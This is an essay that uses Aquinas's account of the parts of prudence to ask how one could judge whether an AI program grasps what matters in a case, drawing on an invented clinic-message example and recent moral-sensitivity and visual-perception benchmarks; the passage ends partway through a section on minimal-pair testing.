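# Judging whether a machine shows understanding, shrewdness and reason: three parts of prudence in Aquinas

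## Prudence, its parts and the machines to be judged

In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas follows Aristotle in defining prudence as right reason applied to action. It is the virtue of reasoning well about what to do. On his account, a prudent decision requires eight things, including understanding (seeing what is at stake in the particular case), shrewdness (a quick and accurate guess at what connects the facts) and reason (good inference from what one knows to what one must do). Neural networks now answer messages, sort requests and propose decisions that once required a person, so somebody has to judge whether a machine's decision shows these three.

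The English word "prudence" can be misleading because it suggests caution or careful saving. In *Aquinas on Good Sense*, McCabe (1986) preferred Jane Austen's phrase "good sense", which Elizabeth Bennet has and her sister Mary, who thinks book-learning is enough, lacks. McCabe, a Dominican like Aquinas, added that an "ignorant" peasant may often have more of it than a professor.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, Aristotle's discussion of prudence, or practical wisdom, was mostly unknown to medieval readers until Robert Grosseteste's complete Latin translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* appeared in about 1248. In that work, Aristotle separates practical wisdom from science because science concerns what cannot be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about such things. He adds that young people become good mathematicians but are not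 usually practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowing particulars as well as universals, and only experience makes particulars familiar.

Aquinas keeps all this. In *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, the *Summa*'s first question on the subject, he limits prudence to matters that have no fixed way of reaching the end. Most arts have fixed ways, but he says that two of them, medicine and navigation, are uncertain enough to require deliberation. The prudent person must know both the general principles and the singular facts, because nobody can apply one thing to another without knowing both. The principles alone are not enough, since in practical matters they hold only for the most part, and exceptions multiply as one gets closer to the actual case.

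Aquinas also calls someone who finds fitting ways to sail a ship or run a business a prudent sailor or businessman. He counts this as true prudence, though imperfect, because its end is some particular affair and not the good of a whole life. Prudence in the full sense also needs right desire, and it concludes in a command to act. The limited kind is the sensible starting point for judging software. A program that handles a clinic's messages, for example, has one particular affair to manage, as the sailor does.

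### Three kinds of part

Aquinas distinguishes three meanings of "part" when he calls understanding and shrewdness parts of the virtue of prudence. He does this in a single article, available in English as New Advent's *Question 48. The parts of prudence*.

An integral part of a virtue is something the virtue needs for its complete act, as a house needs walls, a roof and foundations. A subjective part is a species, as ox and lion are species of animal. Prudence in governing oneself is one species and prudence in governing a multitude is another, which Aquinas divides further into the prudence of armies, households and states. A potential part is a lesser virtue connected with the main one. Aquinas compares potential parts to the soul's powers of nutrition and sensation, which are parts of the soul but don't have its whole power. Prudence has three: one for deliberating well, one for judging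 ordinary cases and one for judging cases where the usual law does not fit.

The first two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Summa Th. I-II*, question 56, article 5, Aquinas says that a good memory is a condition that prudence requires, not a kind of prudence. The same is true of the other integral parts. A shrewd guess is not a small act of prudence, just as a roof is not a small house. Love (2019), in *Aquinas's 'Integral Parts of Prudence' as a Resource for Human Formation*, describes the integral parts as components that the virtue needs to function properly.

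Aquinas assembled his eight integral parts from older lists. Six come from Macrobius, a late Roman writer who claimed to follow the philosopher Plotinus. Memory comes from Cicero, and shrewdness from Aristotle. More exactly, Aristotle supplied *eustochia*, or good conjecture about any matter, and shrewdness in the strict sense is one kind of it.

| Integral part | What it contributes | Where Aquinas found it |
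|---|---|---|
| Memory | Experience of how such matters usually turn out | Cicero |
| Understanding | A right estimate of some particular end, as a starting point for reasoning | Macrobius (also in Cicero) |
| Docility | Readiness to learn from others | Macrobius |
| Shrewdness | A right estimate that one reaches quickly and by oneself | Aristotle |
| Reason | Good use of the power to infer one thing from another | Macrobius |
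| Foresight | Ordering present action to a future end | Macrobius (also in Cicero) |
| Circumspection | Checking the means against the circumstances | Macrobius |
| Caution | Avoiding the harms that come mixed with goods | Macrobius |

The older lists differ in length partly because some divide prudence more finely than others. Cicero lists only three parts, but Aquinas reads Cicero's "understanding" as covering reason, docility and shrewdness.

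The first five parts in the table belong to prudence as a way of knowing, and the last three belong to it as a way of commanding. Aquinas divides the first five further. Memory and understanding are knowledge of the past and the present, respectively. Docility and shrewdness are ways of getting knowledge, from a teacher or by discovery. Reason is using what is known to judge something else.

Understanding, shrewdness and reason are the three parts of prudence that a fast pattern-recognizer might seem to perform. Memory and docility also have rough counterparts in a machine, in what it has stored and what people have taught it, but a decider brings those to a case. The other three happen, if at all, in the handling of the case itself. A person may read a few lines, pick out what matters, find the connection and draw the consequence within a second. A network can return the same answer just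 as fast, and it is hard to tell from the answer alone which of those steps, if any, took place. Another reason to take the three together is that they are consecutive steps in deliberation as Aquinas describes it in Love's account of the vice of hastiness. Deliberation there moves in order from memory of the past to understanding of the present, then to shrewdness about what may follow, then to reasoning that compares one thing with another, and finally to docility toward other people's opinions.

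Reason and understanding serve every kind of knowledge, including geometry, but Aquinas counts them as parts of prudence only so far as they bear on matters of prudence. This restriction matters a good deal for machines. A brilliant proof is excellent inference, but it isn't evidence of the reason that belongs to prudence, because it doesn't settle what to do in a particular case.

### The practical syllogism

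In *The Summa Theologica* (1947, English edition), Aquinas describes the reasoning of prudence as an argument from a general premise and a singular one to a conclusion about a particular action. Philosophers call this a practical syllogism. The general principle is the major premise, the particular fact is the minor premise, and the idea that connects them by appearing in both is the middle term.

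In Aristotle's example, someone who wants to be healthy knows that light meat is wholesome and sees that the dish on the table is chicken, which is light meat, so they eat it. "Light meat" is the middle term because it connects the dish with health but does not appear in the conclusion. According to Aristotle, a person who knows the general principle but cannot tell which meats are light will not produce health, and a person who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Either premise can be mistaken, but general knowledge cannot supply the minor premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* describes the minor premise's role as interpreting the agent's situation in relation to the end. Someone who calls the dish light, rather than cheap or overcooked, is already looking at it with health in view.

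Philosophers disagree about what counts as the conclusion of a practical argument. Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, holds that the conclusion is an action. In his example, a man thinks that he needs a covering and that a coat is a covering, and he makes a coat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* notes that Aristotle never uses the term "practical syllogism", and reads the passage as an analogy for how perception and desire move any animal, whereas the later tradition took it to describe human deliberation. Aquinas does use the form for deliberation. McCabe, following him, thinks it too strict to require an action, since a plan or a command can also be the conclusion. On that view, a written reply that tells someone what to do also counts, which matters for judging machines because a written reply is often all they produce.

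McCabe also holds that people can act sensibly without running through a syllogism in their heads. They can (he says) use one afterwards to spell out their thought and see whether it holds up or was a muddle. So an observer who sets out a machine's decision as a syllogism has checked the decision but hasn't yet learned anything about the process that led to it.

His other point is that an extra premise can never spoil the conclusion of a valid theoretical argument, but it can always spoil that of a practical one. Suppose I want to get to London and this train goes there, so I decide to take it. That is good reasoning until I learn that someone is about to blow up the train. Thinking well about what to do therefore means watching for further facts that would overturn the plan, and no formula lists such facts in advance.

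### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another using many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The input might encode a photograph or a sentence, and the output might be a label or a probability for each of several labels.

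Engineers set the weights by training, not by hand. A training procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The trained network then gives useful outputs for new examples, at least when they resemble those in the training data. Nobody has to state a rule for telling an urgent message from a routine one, and afterwards there is usually no such rule to read off the weights.

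A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, the program selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. After this initial training, developers refine the model for particular tasks in a second stage called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, reports that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

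A single pass is one run of a network from input to output, with no written intermediate steps. For example, a clinic's program might read a message and immediately return the label "appointments". The message goes through each layer once, however hard it is to classify.

A language model can also produce written reasoning, which many researchers call chain of thought, before it answers. This reasoning changes the calculation, because every piece of text the model writes becomes part of the input for its next run. Later steps can therefore use partial results from earlier ones. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to produce long written reasoning before they answer.

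### A message to a clinic

An invented case illustrates the three parts in practice. A daughter writes to a clinic's message line that her father began a blood thinner last week, fell on Sunday, and is "a bit muddled today". She asks whether the clinic could move his Thursday appointment.

The daughter asks to change the day. Judged by that request alone, offering her another day is right, as it is for most messages like this one. But the other facts change that judgement, much as the bomb changes the judgement about the trip to London. Blood thinners slow clotting, so a knock on the head that would otherwise have done little can start a bleed inside the skull, which may build up for days before anyone notices. Confusion can be an early sign. The daughter has supplied every fact a nurse would need, but she has not put them together, and she may have mentioned the confusion only to explain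 why Thursday is awkward.

A reader of the message would use understanding to see that the father's life is at stake, and shrewdness to hit on a bleed in the skull as the link between the new drug, the fall and the confusion. The reader would use reason to conclude that the father needs emergency care now, whatever happens with Thursday.

The reasoning forms a short practical syllogism: anyone who may be bleeding inside the skull needs emergency care at once; this man may be bleeding inside the skull; so he should get emergency care at once. The middle term is the possible bleed, which the daughter did not mention.

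Suppose the clinic's program correctly tells her to call an ambulance. The program might be a small network that sorts messages in a single pass, or a reasoning model that first writes a page about anticoagulants. Either way, the father gets to hospital, but the clinic's manager still does not know whether the program will answer the next message correctly. A program that marked every message containing the word "fell" as an emergency would also have got him to hospital, but it would make the same recommendation for a patient whose blood pressure "fell nicely on the new tablets".

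## What understanding requires

The program that flags every message containing the word "fell" lacks understanding in Aquinas's terms, because nothing in how it works corresponds to seeing that the father's life is at stake. Aquinas discusses this part of prudence in a short article of the *Summa* (Second Part of the Second Part, question 49, article 2), explaining why prudence needs it and what it grasps.

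### Where practical reasoning starts

Aquinas argues that all reasoning proceeds from some understanding, because anyone who draws a conclusion starts from statements they take as primary. Prudence is right reason applied to action, so its whole process must also have its source in understanding. The argument assumes Aristotle's view that syllogisms have starting points that nobody reaches by syllogism. Otherwise, every premise would need an argument before anyone could use it, and reasoning could never begin.

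Aquinas uses "understanding" to mean a right estimate of a principle that the reasoner takes as evident in itself, rather than the intellect, which every human being has. Because the estimate must be right, someone who reads the daughter's message, feels sure that it is about scheduling, and reasons impeccably from there hasn't shown even a weak form of understanding. Their starting point is wrong, so their good reasoning only takes them further from the father's trouble.

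Aquinas considers three objections to counting understanding as part of prudence. One is that Aristotle lists the two as separate intellectual virtues, and one member of a division can't be part of another. Aquinas replies that the virtue on Aristotle's list grasps universal principles, while the understanding that belongs to prudence grasps something particular. Another objection is that understanding is a gift of the Holy Spirit that corresponds to faith, which is a different virtue from prudence. Aquinas answers that the gift is a quick insight into divine things, and that "understanding" has another sense here.

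The remaining objection, which is harder, is that prudence deals with singular actions, whereas the intellect knows universal and immaterial things, so understanding seems to be the wrong kind of knowledge for prudence. Aquinas answers that a right estimate of a particular end is called both understanding, because its object is a starting point, and a sense, because its object is a particular.

(The vocabulary can trip up anyone who goes back to Aristotle in English. In the usual translation, "understanding" means sound judgement of what someone else says about practical matters. What Aquinas calls understanding appears there as "intuitive reason", for the Greek *nous*.)

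In his reply about classification, Aquinas argues that prudence must proceed from a "twofold understanding", because a practical syllogism has both a universal and a singular premise. The first kind of understanding is the intellectual virtue by which people grasp universal practical principles, such as that one should do evil to no man. He thinks people know these principles naturally. The second grasps what he calls an extreme, the point at which reasoning meets the individual case. He describes this as something primary, singular and contingent (it could have been otherwise), and it supplies the minor premise.

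Only this grasp of the particular case counts as the understanding that is part of prudence. The clinic's program may produce excellent general statements about blood thinners and head injuries, and affirm that patients' safety comes before the appointment schedule. But these are major premises, and the program could state them without understanding anything about this father.

### A minor premise that is also an end

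Aquinas says that this understanding grasps the minor premise, but he then says that it grasps "some singular end", and concludes that understanding as a part of prudence is a right estimate of some particular end. This is odd because, on the usual view, the minor premise doesn't contain the end. *On Conscience and Prudence*, an article on the Thomist tradition, places what is wanted, needed or good in the major premise. In Aristotle's chicken example, health is the end, and the minor premise just states a fact about the dish, that it is chicken.

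Aquinas also seems to have ruled out this possibility. In *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, he says that natural reason, not prudence, sets the ends of the moral virtues. He calls this natural reason synderesis, meaning people's natural grasp of the first principles of action. Prudence works out the means to those ends, so it is strange that it should need an estimate of an end as one of its parts.

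Scholars have long argued over a related formula, that virtue makes the goal correct and prudence does the same for the things that promote it. *Prudence and practical principles* (Hoffmann, Müller and Perkams, 2013) approaches the formula by asking how Aquinas thinks people know the ends of moral life. A judge faces the narrower question of what someone has to grasp about a particular case before they can start reasoning about what to do.

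The simplest solution is to treat "end" as a loose expression and the minor premise as an ordinary fact, but this makes the test very easy and ignores how consistently Aquinas uses the word. The judge would ask whether the program got the facts of the message right: a new blood thinner, a fall on Sunday, confusion today. The daughter would pass that test, and she still wanted to talk about Thursday. In his next article, on docility, Aquinas advises learning from old people because they have acquired a sound understanding of the *ends* in practical matters.

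A more demanding reading takes the word "end" literally. In *Summa Th. II-II*, question 47, Aquinas divides the particulars of action into ends and means, so something particular can be an end. Natural reason may already have settled that human life is worth preserving, but somebody still has to recognize that a life needs preserving in a particular case. Recognizing that an end applies is different from setting it, so this reading doesn't conflict with what Aquinas says about synderesis. At the clinic, the judge would ask what the program's reply is for. A reply that accurately lists all the danger signs but then offers a free slot on Friday has the wrong particular end.

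*Cogitativa y Prudentia Iuris* (Muszalski, 2013) suggests a third possibility for the minor premise by comparing prudence with a judge's reasoning in court. The law provides the major premise. The judge then sorts the facts of the case by criteria of value, and this assessment is the minor premise from which the decision follows. On this account the minor premise is a fact that someone has already seen as good or harmful. The person judging the clinic's program would ask whether the program treated the word "muddled" as a danger to the father or as the reason why Thursday is inconvenient.

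In the passage Aquinas cites for his claim, Aristotle writes that particular facts are the starting points for grasping the end, because people reach universals from particulars. If Aquinas has this in mind, a particular counts as an end because people learn what their ends amount to from cases like it. A nurse, for example, learns what keeping patients safe involves by looking after many of them. Someone who reads Aquinas this way can't judge from one message whether a program shows understanding. They have to ask what it has learned from earlier cases, and if it has learned only that "fell" goes with emergencies, it has learned the wrong thing.

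The second and third readings fit Aquinas's words best, and in practice they are nearly the same. "This man's life is in danger" is a singular and contingent statement, as a minor premise must be, and it also identifies the end at stake, which the decision has to secure.

In the clinic case, the minor premise of the syllogism about the father was that he may be bleeding inside the skull. A reader has to infer this from the message. But Aquinas says that understanding grasps a *primary* singular, which here is that something is wrong with the father himself and that it could kill him. A reader who grasps this has a reason to look for a link between the drug, the fall and the confusion, and finding that link takes shrewdness.

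### Aristotle on perceiving the particular

Aquinas follows the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* when he calls this understanding a sense. Aristotle points out in chapter 8 that deliberation can go wrong in two ways. A person may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may not know that this particular water is heavy. He says the second kind of knowledge comes from perception, not science. He compares this perception to perceiving that the figure in front of us is a triangle, and distinguishes it from seeing colours or hearing sounds.

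The comparison is a good one. The eye takes in lines, but seeing a triangle means taking them together as a figure of a certain kind, and argument can't bring a person to see it. If someone looks straight at three joined lines and doesn't see a triangle, one can only point again. Much the same is true of a reader who has read all the father's symptoms and doesn't see that he is in danger.

In chapter 8 Aristotle contrasts practical wisdom with intuitive reason, which grasps first premises that nobody can give a reason for. In chapter 11 he says that intuitive reason deals with the ultimates "in both directions". It grasps both the unchanging first terms of demonstrations and the last, variable fact in practical reasoning. People must have perception of these variable facts, he writes, "and this perception is intuitive reason." Renero asks in *Nous and Aisthēsis* how one faculty can grasp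 both universals and particulars if Aristotle defines cognitive faculties by their likeness to their objects. One possible answer is Aquinas's twofold understanding, in which two kinds of grasp share a name because argument starts from both.

Conderana Cerrillo, in *Ethical perception*, argues from the same book that Aristotle has a doctrine of ethical perception, and not only of perception that is ethically relevant. At the clinic, a person might perceive that the father is confused and then work out that this is important, or might perceive the confusion as something that calls for help. If Conderana Cerrillo is right, Aristotle allows for the second, and the evaluative reading of Aquinas's minor premise has a precedent in the *Ethics*.

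This ability comes with experience, so Aristotle recommends attending to what experienced people say without proof no less than to demonstrations, because such people have an eye to see with. An experienced receptionist might say "I don't like the sound of that", be unable to explain why, and still have understood the message. A fluent explanation proves little by itself. Aristotle remarks that in subjects whose first principles come from experience, the young have no conviction about those principles and "merely use the proper language". That warning applies with some force to a program trained largely on other people's language.

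He also thinks that bad character can blind a person to the starting points of action. Pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do, though not about the angles of a triangle, and a person whom they have ruined no longer sees what the action is for. He concludes that the end is evident only to a good person. Taken strictly, this would rule out a clinic program before anyone examined it. It rules out less if we ask only about the limited prudence of the sailor or the businessman, who need a sound view of one affair. A judge would still have reason to be suspicious of what the program treats as the point of a message, because if the clinic's managers had tuned it to clear its queue quickly, the effect might show up there.

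### The inner sense

Aquinas says this perception belongs to an interior sense "whereby we judge of a particular." He discusses this sense earlier, in *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, when replying to the objection that many people with keen outward senses have no prudence. He agrees that such people lack it. He says prudence is chiefly in the reason but also extends to the interior sense, which memory and experience perfect so that it judges particular cases promptly.

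This is the cogitative power, one of four inner senses in Aquinas's theory of the mind. The common sense brings together what the outward senses take in, so that a person is aware of one apple rather than a separate colour, smell and texture. Imagination keeps the resulting impression. The cogitative power deals with features that no outward sense detects, and memory retains them.

The standard example of such features comes from animals. A sheep runs from a wolf because it perceives a natural enemy, Aquinas says in question 78 of the *Summa*'s First Part, not because the wolf's colour or shape is unpleasant to look at. Being an enemy isn't a colour or a shape, so the sheep must perceive it by some other means, which Aquinas calls the estimative power. He calls what this power perceives an "intention", a technical term unrelated to planning. A bird gathers straw because the same power lets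 it perceive that straw is useful for a nest. Animals perceive intentions by natural instinct, but human beings perceive them partly by comparing one particular with another, so Aquinas gives the human power its own name.

Barker (2020), in *The Cogitative Power*, traces the idea to two earlier commentators on Aristotle. Avicenna introduced the estimative power to explain how animals perceive harm and benefit. Averroes rejected it as unnecessary and used "cogitative" for the power by which a person perceives an individual as such, for example that the man approaching is Socrates. Aquinas combined the two accounts, so the human power in his theory perceives both individuals and harm or benefit. This helps somewhat with the puzzle about ends. If a person grasps the minor premise by a power that perceives both this individual and what is good or bad, it isn't surprising that Aquinas describes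 the result as a particular fact in one line and a particular end in the next.

In *Aquinas on Perceiving, Thinking, Understanding, and Cognizing Individuals*, De Haan uses Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's *De Anima* to explain how a person's grasp of danger differs from a sheep's. By the cogitative power, a person apprehends an individual "as existing under a common nature", such as this man as a man or this piece of wood as wood. A sheep apprehends its lamb as something to nurse and the grass as something to eat. De Haan thinks the sheep must still perceive the individual lamb, and not only an opportunity for action, because a mare treats the same foal now as something to feed and now as something to protect. She perceives the foal, but always as something to act on or be affected by.

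The difference is important for anyone judging a decision. A minor premise has to attach a general term to an individual, or it can't connect with the major premise. "This man is in danger of his life" does that, and so a principle about people in danger of their lives can take hold of it. The sheep responds correctly to a particular threat and has no premise at all. A correct and well-timed alarm is therefore compatible with something less than understanding in Aquinas's sense. (Whether a network could have anything like the cogitative power is a separate question.)

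Barker stresses how close the two powers are. Aquinas says they are the same power, more perfect in human beings because of an "overflow" from reason, and Barker takes this to be a difference of degree. But of the six functions Barker finds in Aquinas's scattered remarks, animals share only two, perceiving harm and benefit and perceiving individuals. The other four depend on the intellect: preparing images for abstraction, assisting the intellect's indirect knowledge of individuals, forming the minor premise of a practical syllogism, and reasoning from one particular to another. So Barker and De Haan agree that nobody forms a minor premise by instinct alone.

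Barker also argues that humans must have a judging power below the intellect. A person can judge that a third piece of cake shouldn't be eaten, given its calories, and that it is desirable, given its flavour. One power can't judge the same thing in opposite ways in the same respect, so there must be two. But calories and flavour are different respects, which weakens the argument. Still, people do experience this conflict, and any account of practical judgement has to allow for it.

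### How the inner sense works with the intellect

Aquinas needs such a power because he holds that the human intellect works by abstracting from individual matter, so it knows directly what a human being is, but not this human being. Critics since the thirteenth century have objected that he therefore can't explain how people think about individuals. De Haan replies that people do this by the cogitative power, and that the critics have looked for the explanation in the wrong place. On his reading, "practical reason" in Aquinas normally means two powers working together, with the intellect supplying the major premise and the cogitative power the minor. De Haan adds that, strictly speaking, the human being understands by means of both powers, and neither power itself understands anything.

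De Haan also cites Aquinas's commentary on the *Ethics*, where Aquinas calls this power "understanding" when a person judges a particular outright and "particular reason" when they move from one particular to another. Elsewhere Aquinas says that such a perception occurs at once, without hesitation or step-by-step thought, as when someone hears a man speak and perceives that he is alive. So the absence of intermediate steps doesn't count against understanding, for example when a nurse reads three lines and sees that a man is in danger.

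Yet people acquire this immediacy through practice. Muszalski explains that sight can't take on habits, because nature has fixed it on colours, but the cogitative power can be improved by practice because reason can direct it to one object or another. A judge, for example, evaluates many cases over the years, remembers those evaluations and uses them to assess the case in hand. Aquinas similarly says of experience in general that it reduces the infinite number of singular cases to a limited number that usually occur, and that knowing these is enough for human prudence.

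Muszalski concludes that reason is the primary subject of prudence and the cogitative power a secondary one. A philosophy blog post, *The Cogitative Sense* (2025), gives the lower power more weight, holding that prudence works primarily by organizing it. The two views are compatible as long as reason does the organizing. On either view, most of what a person gains from long practice is a readiness to see particular cases for what they are.

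That readiness can fail on its own. In a passage that Muszalski discusses, Aquinas says that pleasure or some other passion can corrupt a person's judgement about the particular action without affecting their universal judgement. Such a person would still answer any general question about what people ought to do correctly, so an examiner who asked only general questions would never find the fault.

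### What a judge must look for

Understanding also requires using the right particular judgement, not just having it in mind. *Aquinas's Two Different Accounts of Akrasia*, a paper on acting against one's better judgement, notes that for Aristotle a practical syllogism succeeds only if its premises are "known and used".

A judge must therefore look for a correct estimate of what is at stake in this case, and for evidence that the decision rests on it. If asked, the clinic's program might say that confusion after a fall is dangerous, and even that it is dangerous for this father. But it has shown understanding only if it sends for the ambulance because his confusion threatens his life, and a judge can't establish that from its reply alone.

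## How to test whether a machine sees what matters in a case

The most common mistake in testing for understanding is to write cases that contain little besides the relevant facts. Suppose an examiner turns the daughter's message into a test question: "An elderly man on a blood thinner has a fall and becomes confused. What should his family do?" The answer "call an ambulance" shows some medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the program can pick out what matters in the message, because the examiner has already done that. The examiner left out the appointment, put the three facts side by side, replaced "a bit muddled" with "confused", and asked about the man instead of about Thursday.

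### Cases that do the seeing for the machine

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) describe how whoever writes a test case picks out what matters for the reader, which they call "pre-highlighting". The writer keeps the details that are obviously morally important and leaves out the weather, the furniture and the brand names. The reader can tell what is at stake from verbs like "steal" and "save", and can tell from the closing question that there is a dilemma. Readers also assume that writers mention things for a reason, so almost any detail in a short case probably matters.

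Most tests also check only the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus on whether models can match human judgements. But Kilov and colleagues point out that a program could predict perfectly how people answer arithmetic questions, mistakes included, without knowing any arithmetic.

The researchers ran two experiments to find out how much pre-highlighting makes language models look better than they are. The first used twelve standard cases from four published collections, including the well-known one about Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. Six language models and 22 members of the public took part. For each case they answered, they named up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave reasons, recommended an action and said what further information would help. The researchers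 kept only the best of the four to six human answers to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers two at a time and picked the better one on each of the five tasks.

The second experiment used twelve unpublished cases. The researchers had GPT-4o, one of the six models, rewrite 30 real-life stories to remove morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher chose the best twelve. These cases mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one, Ethan visits a home to decide whether the family can adopt a cat. It has rained recently, a train goes by, and Ethan is slim and tall. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan has already refused the adoption, and the question is what else, if anything, he should do. As with the daughter's message, the stated subject is less serious than something else in the story, here the children's condition.

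For this round the researchers added answers from nine professional philosophers, and 586 new assessors made the comparisons. The table gives the scores for identifying the relevant features, with the human answers set at zero. The percentages, calculated from the scores, show how often an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the human one.

| Model | Standard cases | Buried facts |
|---|---|---|
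| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the standard cases, no model did significantly worse than the human answers at any of the five tasks. On the buried cases, three models did worse at identifying what mattered, and two of them (Claude and Gemini) also did worse at weighing it, but no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This is roughly what one would expect if the models' starting points were at fault. The assessors judged each answer's reasons in light of the features it had already picked out, so a respondent could start from a poor list and argue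 well from it without being marked down on the later tasks.

The reversal is striking, but the second experiment changed several things at once. Its cases were new as well as cluttered, whereas the earlier, published cases may have been in the models' training data. Most of the assessors were British, whereas most of the earlier ones had lived in North America. GPT-4o competed on cases it had rewritten, which may have helped it. The philosophers also did no better than the public on any task, perhaps because ordinary people are good at these tasks or because the assessors couldn't tell an excellent list of features from a decent one. The experiments give good reason to distrust high scores on tidy cases, but they don't show how much of the drop came from burying the facts.

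### Newer models and irrelevant detail

The six models are now old, and largely the same group has tested newer ones with a more favourable result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Guyot and colleagues generated 1,000 short moral cases. They sometimes inserted irrelevant details, and sometimes put an unrelated chat history or a short emotional story before the case. The stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which selected mild narratives with no moral lesson and little bearing on the dilemmas they accompanied.

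Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the clutter. The researchers then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. As a baseline for failure, they also compared lists from pairs of unrelated cases, which averaged 0.61. The clean and cluttered lists for the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, well above the baseline for every model. A much smaller, older model scored at or below the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

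The clutter often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think this is mostly a change of format, with the same content split into more or fewer items, though they concede their measure might be too coarse to detect a real moral shift. They also say a stable list isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that gave the same vague answer to every case would score perfectly on stability.

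Another reason for caution is that the researchers wanted clear examples, so they selected cases whose wording scored high in a dictionary of moral vocabulary. The clutter therefore surrounded facts that were still described in moral language, whereas the 2025 experiment had removed such wording. Both studies also asked outright for the morally relevant features, which told the model that there were some, a hint the daughter did not give. So there is decent evidence that newer models are hard to distract from a moral fact once the wording or the question has hinted at it, but much less evidence about how they handle moral facts without such hints.

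### Seeing a picture and seeing what is at stake

A clinic also receives photographs, and a program may get the facts in them wrong before it has to judge which ones matter. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models for this kind of elementary failure. They collected mistakes by leading models that people had shared on social media, worked out which narrow abilities the mistakes involved, and wrote new questions for each ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and easy for people to answer, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

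The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they completed only 85.8% of the families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models completed 18.6%.

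GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It did much better than that, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. A program with a high average can still fail repeatedly on one kind of case, such as elderly patients who play down their symptoms, and a judge couldn't tell this from the average alone.

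The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general, since it was built from questions that some model had already failed. It also doesn't show that people do better than models on a single try. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8%, below the leading models, although at least three of the four raters got every original question right.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Only 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, so images caused a disproportionate share of the errors. Letting the models reason longer before answering reduced these errors far less than it reduced errors on text and symbols.

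Other tests gave similar results. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% and was low even in models that did well overall. Inspecting images more often doesn't reliably help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on scientific images and gave them tools to inspect them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used such tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

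Aquinas's point about starting points applies here too. If the program miscounts the mugs, its later reasoning about them will rest on the wrong number, however careful that reasoning is. Whenever a decision depends on a picture, someone has to compare the program's description with the picture itself.

But accurate perception is only the beginning of understanding, because nothing is at stake in how many mugs are steaming. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test that comes somewhat closer. One of its photographs shows a light aircraft in a hangar with people around it, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew preparing the aircraft. The open access panels show that they are crew. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "visitors" on all three attempts. (Elorian chose this example for display, so it gives no idea of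 how common such mistakes are.)

A model might identify every object in the photograph and still miss what the open panels mean. Even if it labels the people "crew", it has only described them. Someone about to start the engine also needs to see that those people could be hurt. This is what Aquinas means by the estimate of a particular end. It depends on what the observer is about to do as well as on what the photograph shows, so a test for it has to include a decision.

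### Testing with minimal pairs

The most practical test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of cases that differ in only one fact. In some pairs that fact should change what the program does, and in others it shouldn't.

For a decisive pair, the judge could change the daughter's "he's a bit muddled today" to "he's a bit bored today". The message keeps its length, tone and request about Thursday, but the man, who has had a fall, now needs a phone call from a nurse instead of an ambulance. For an irrelevant pair, the judge could keep "muddled" and move the appointment to Wednesday.

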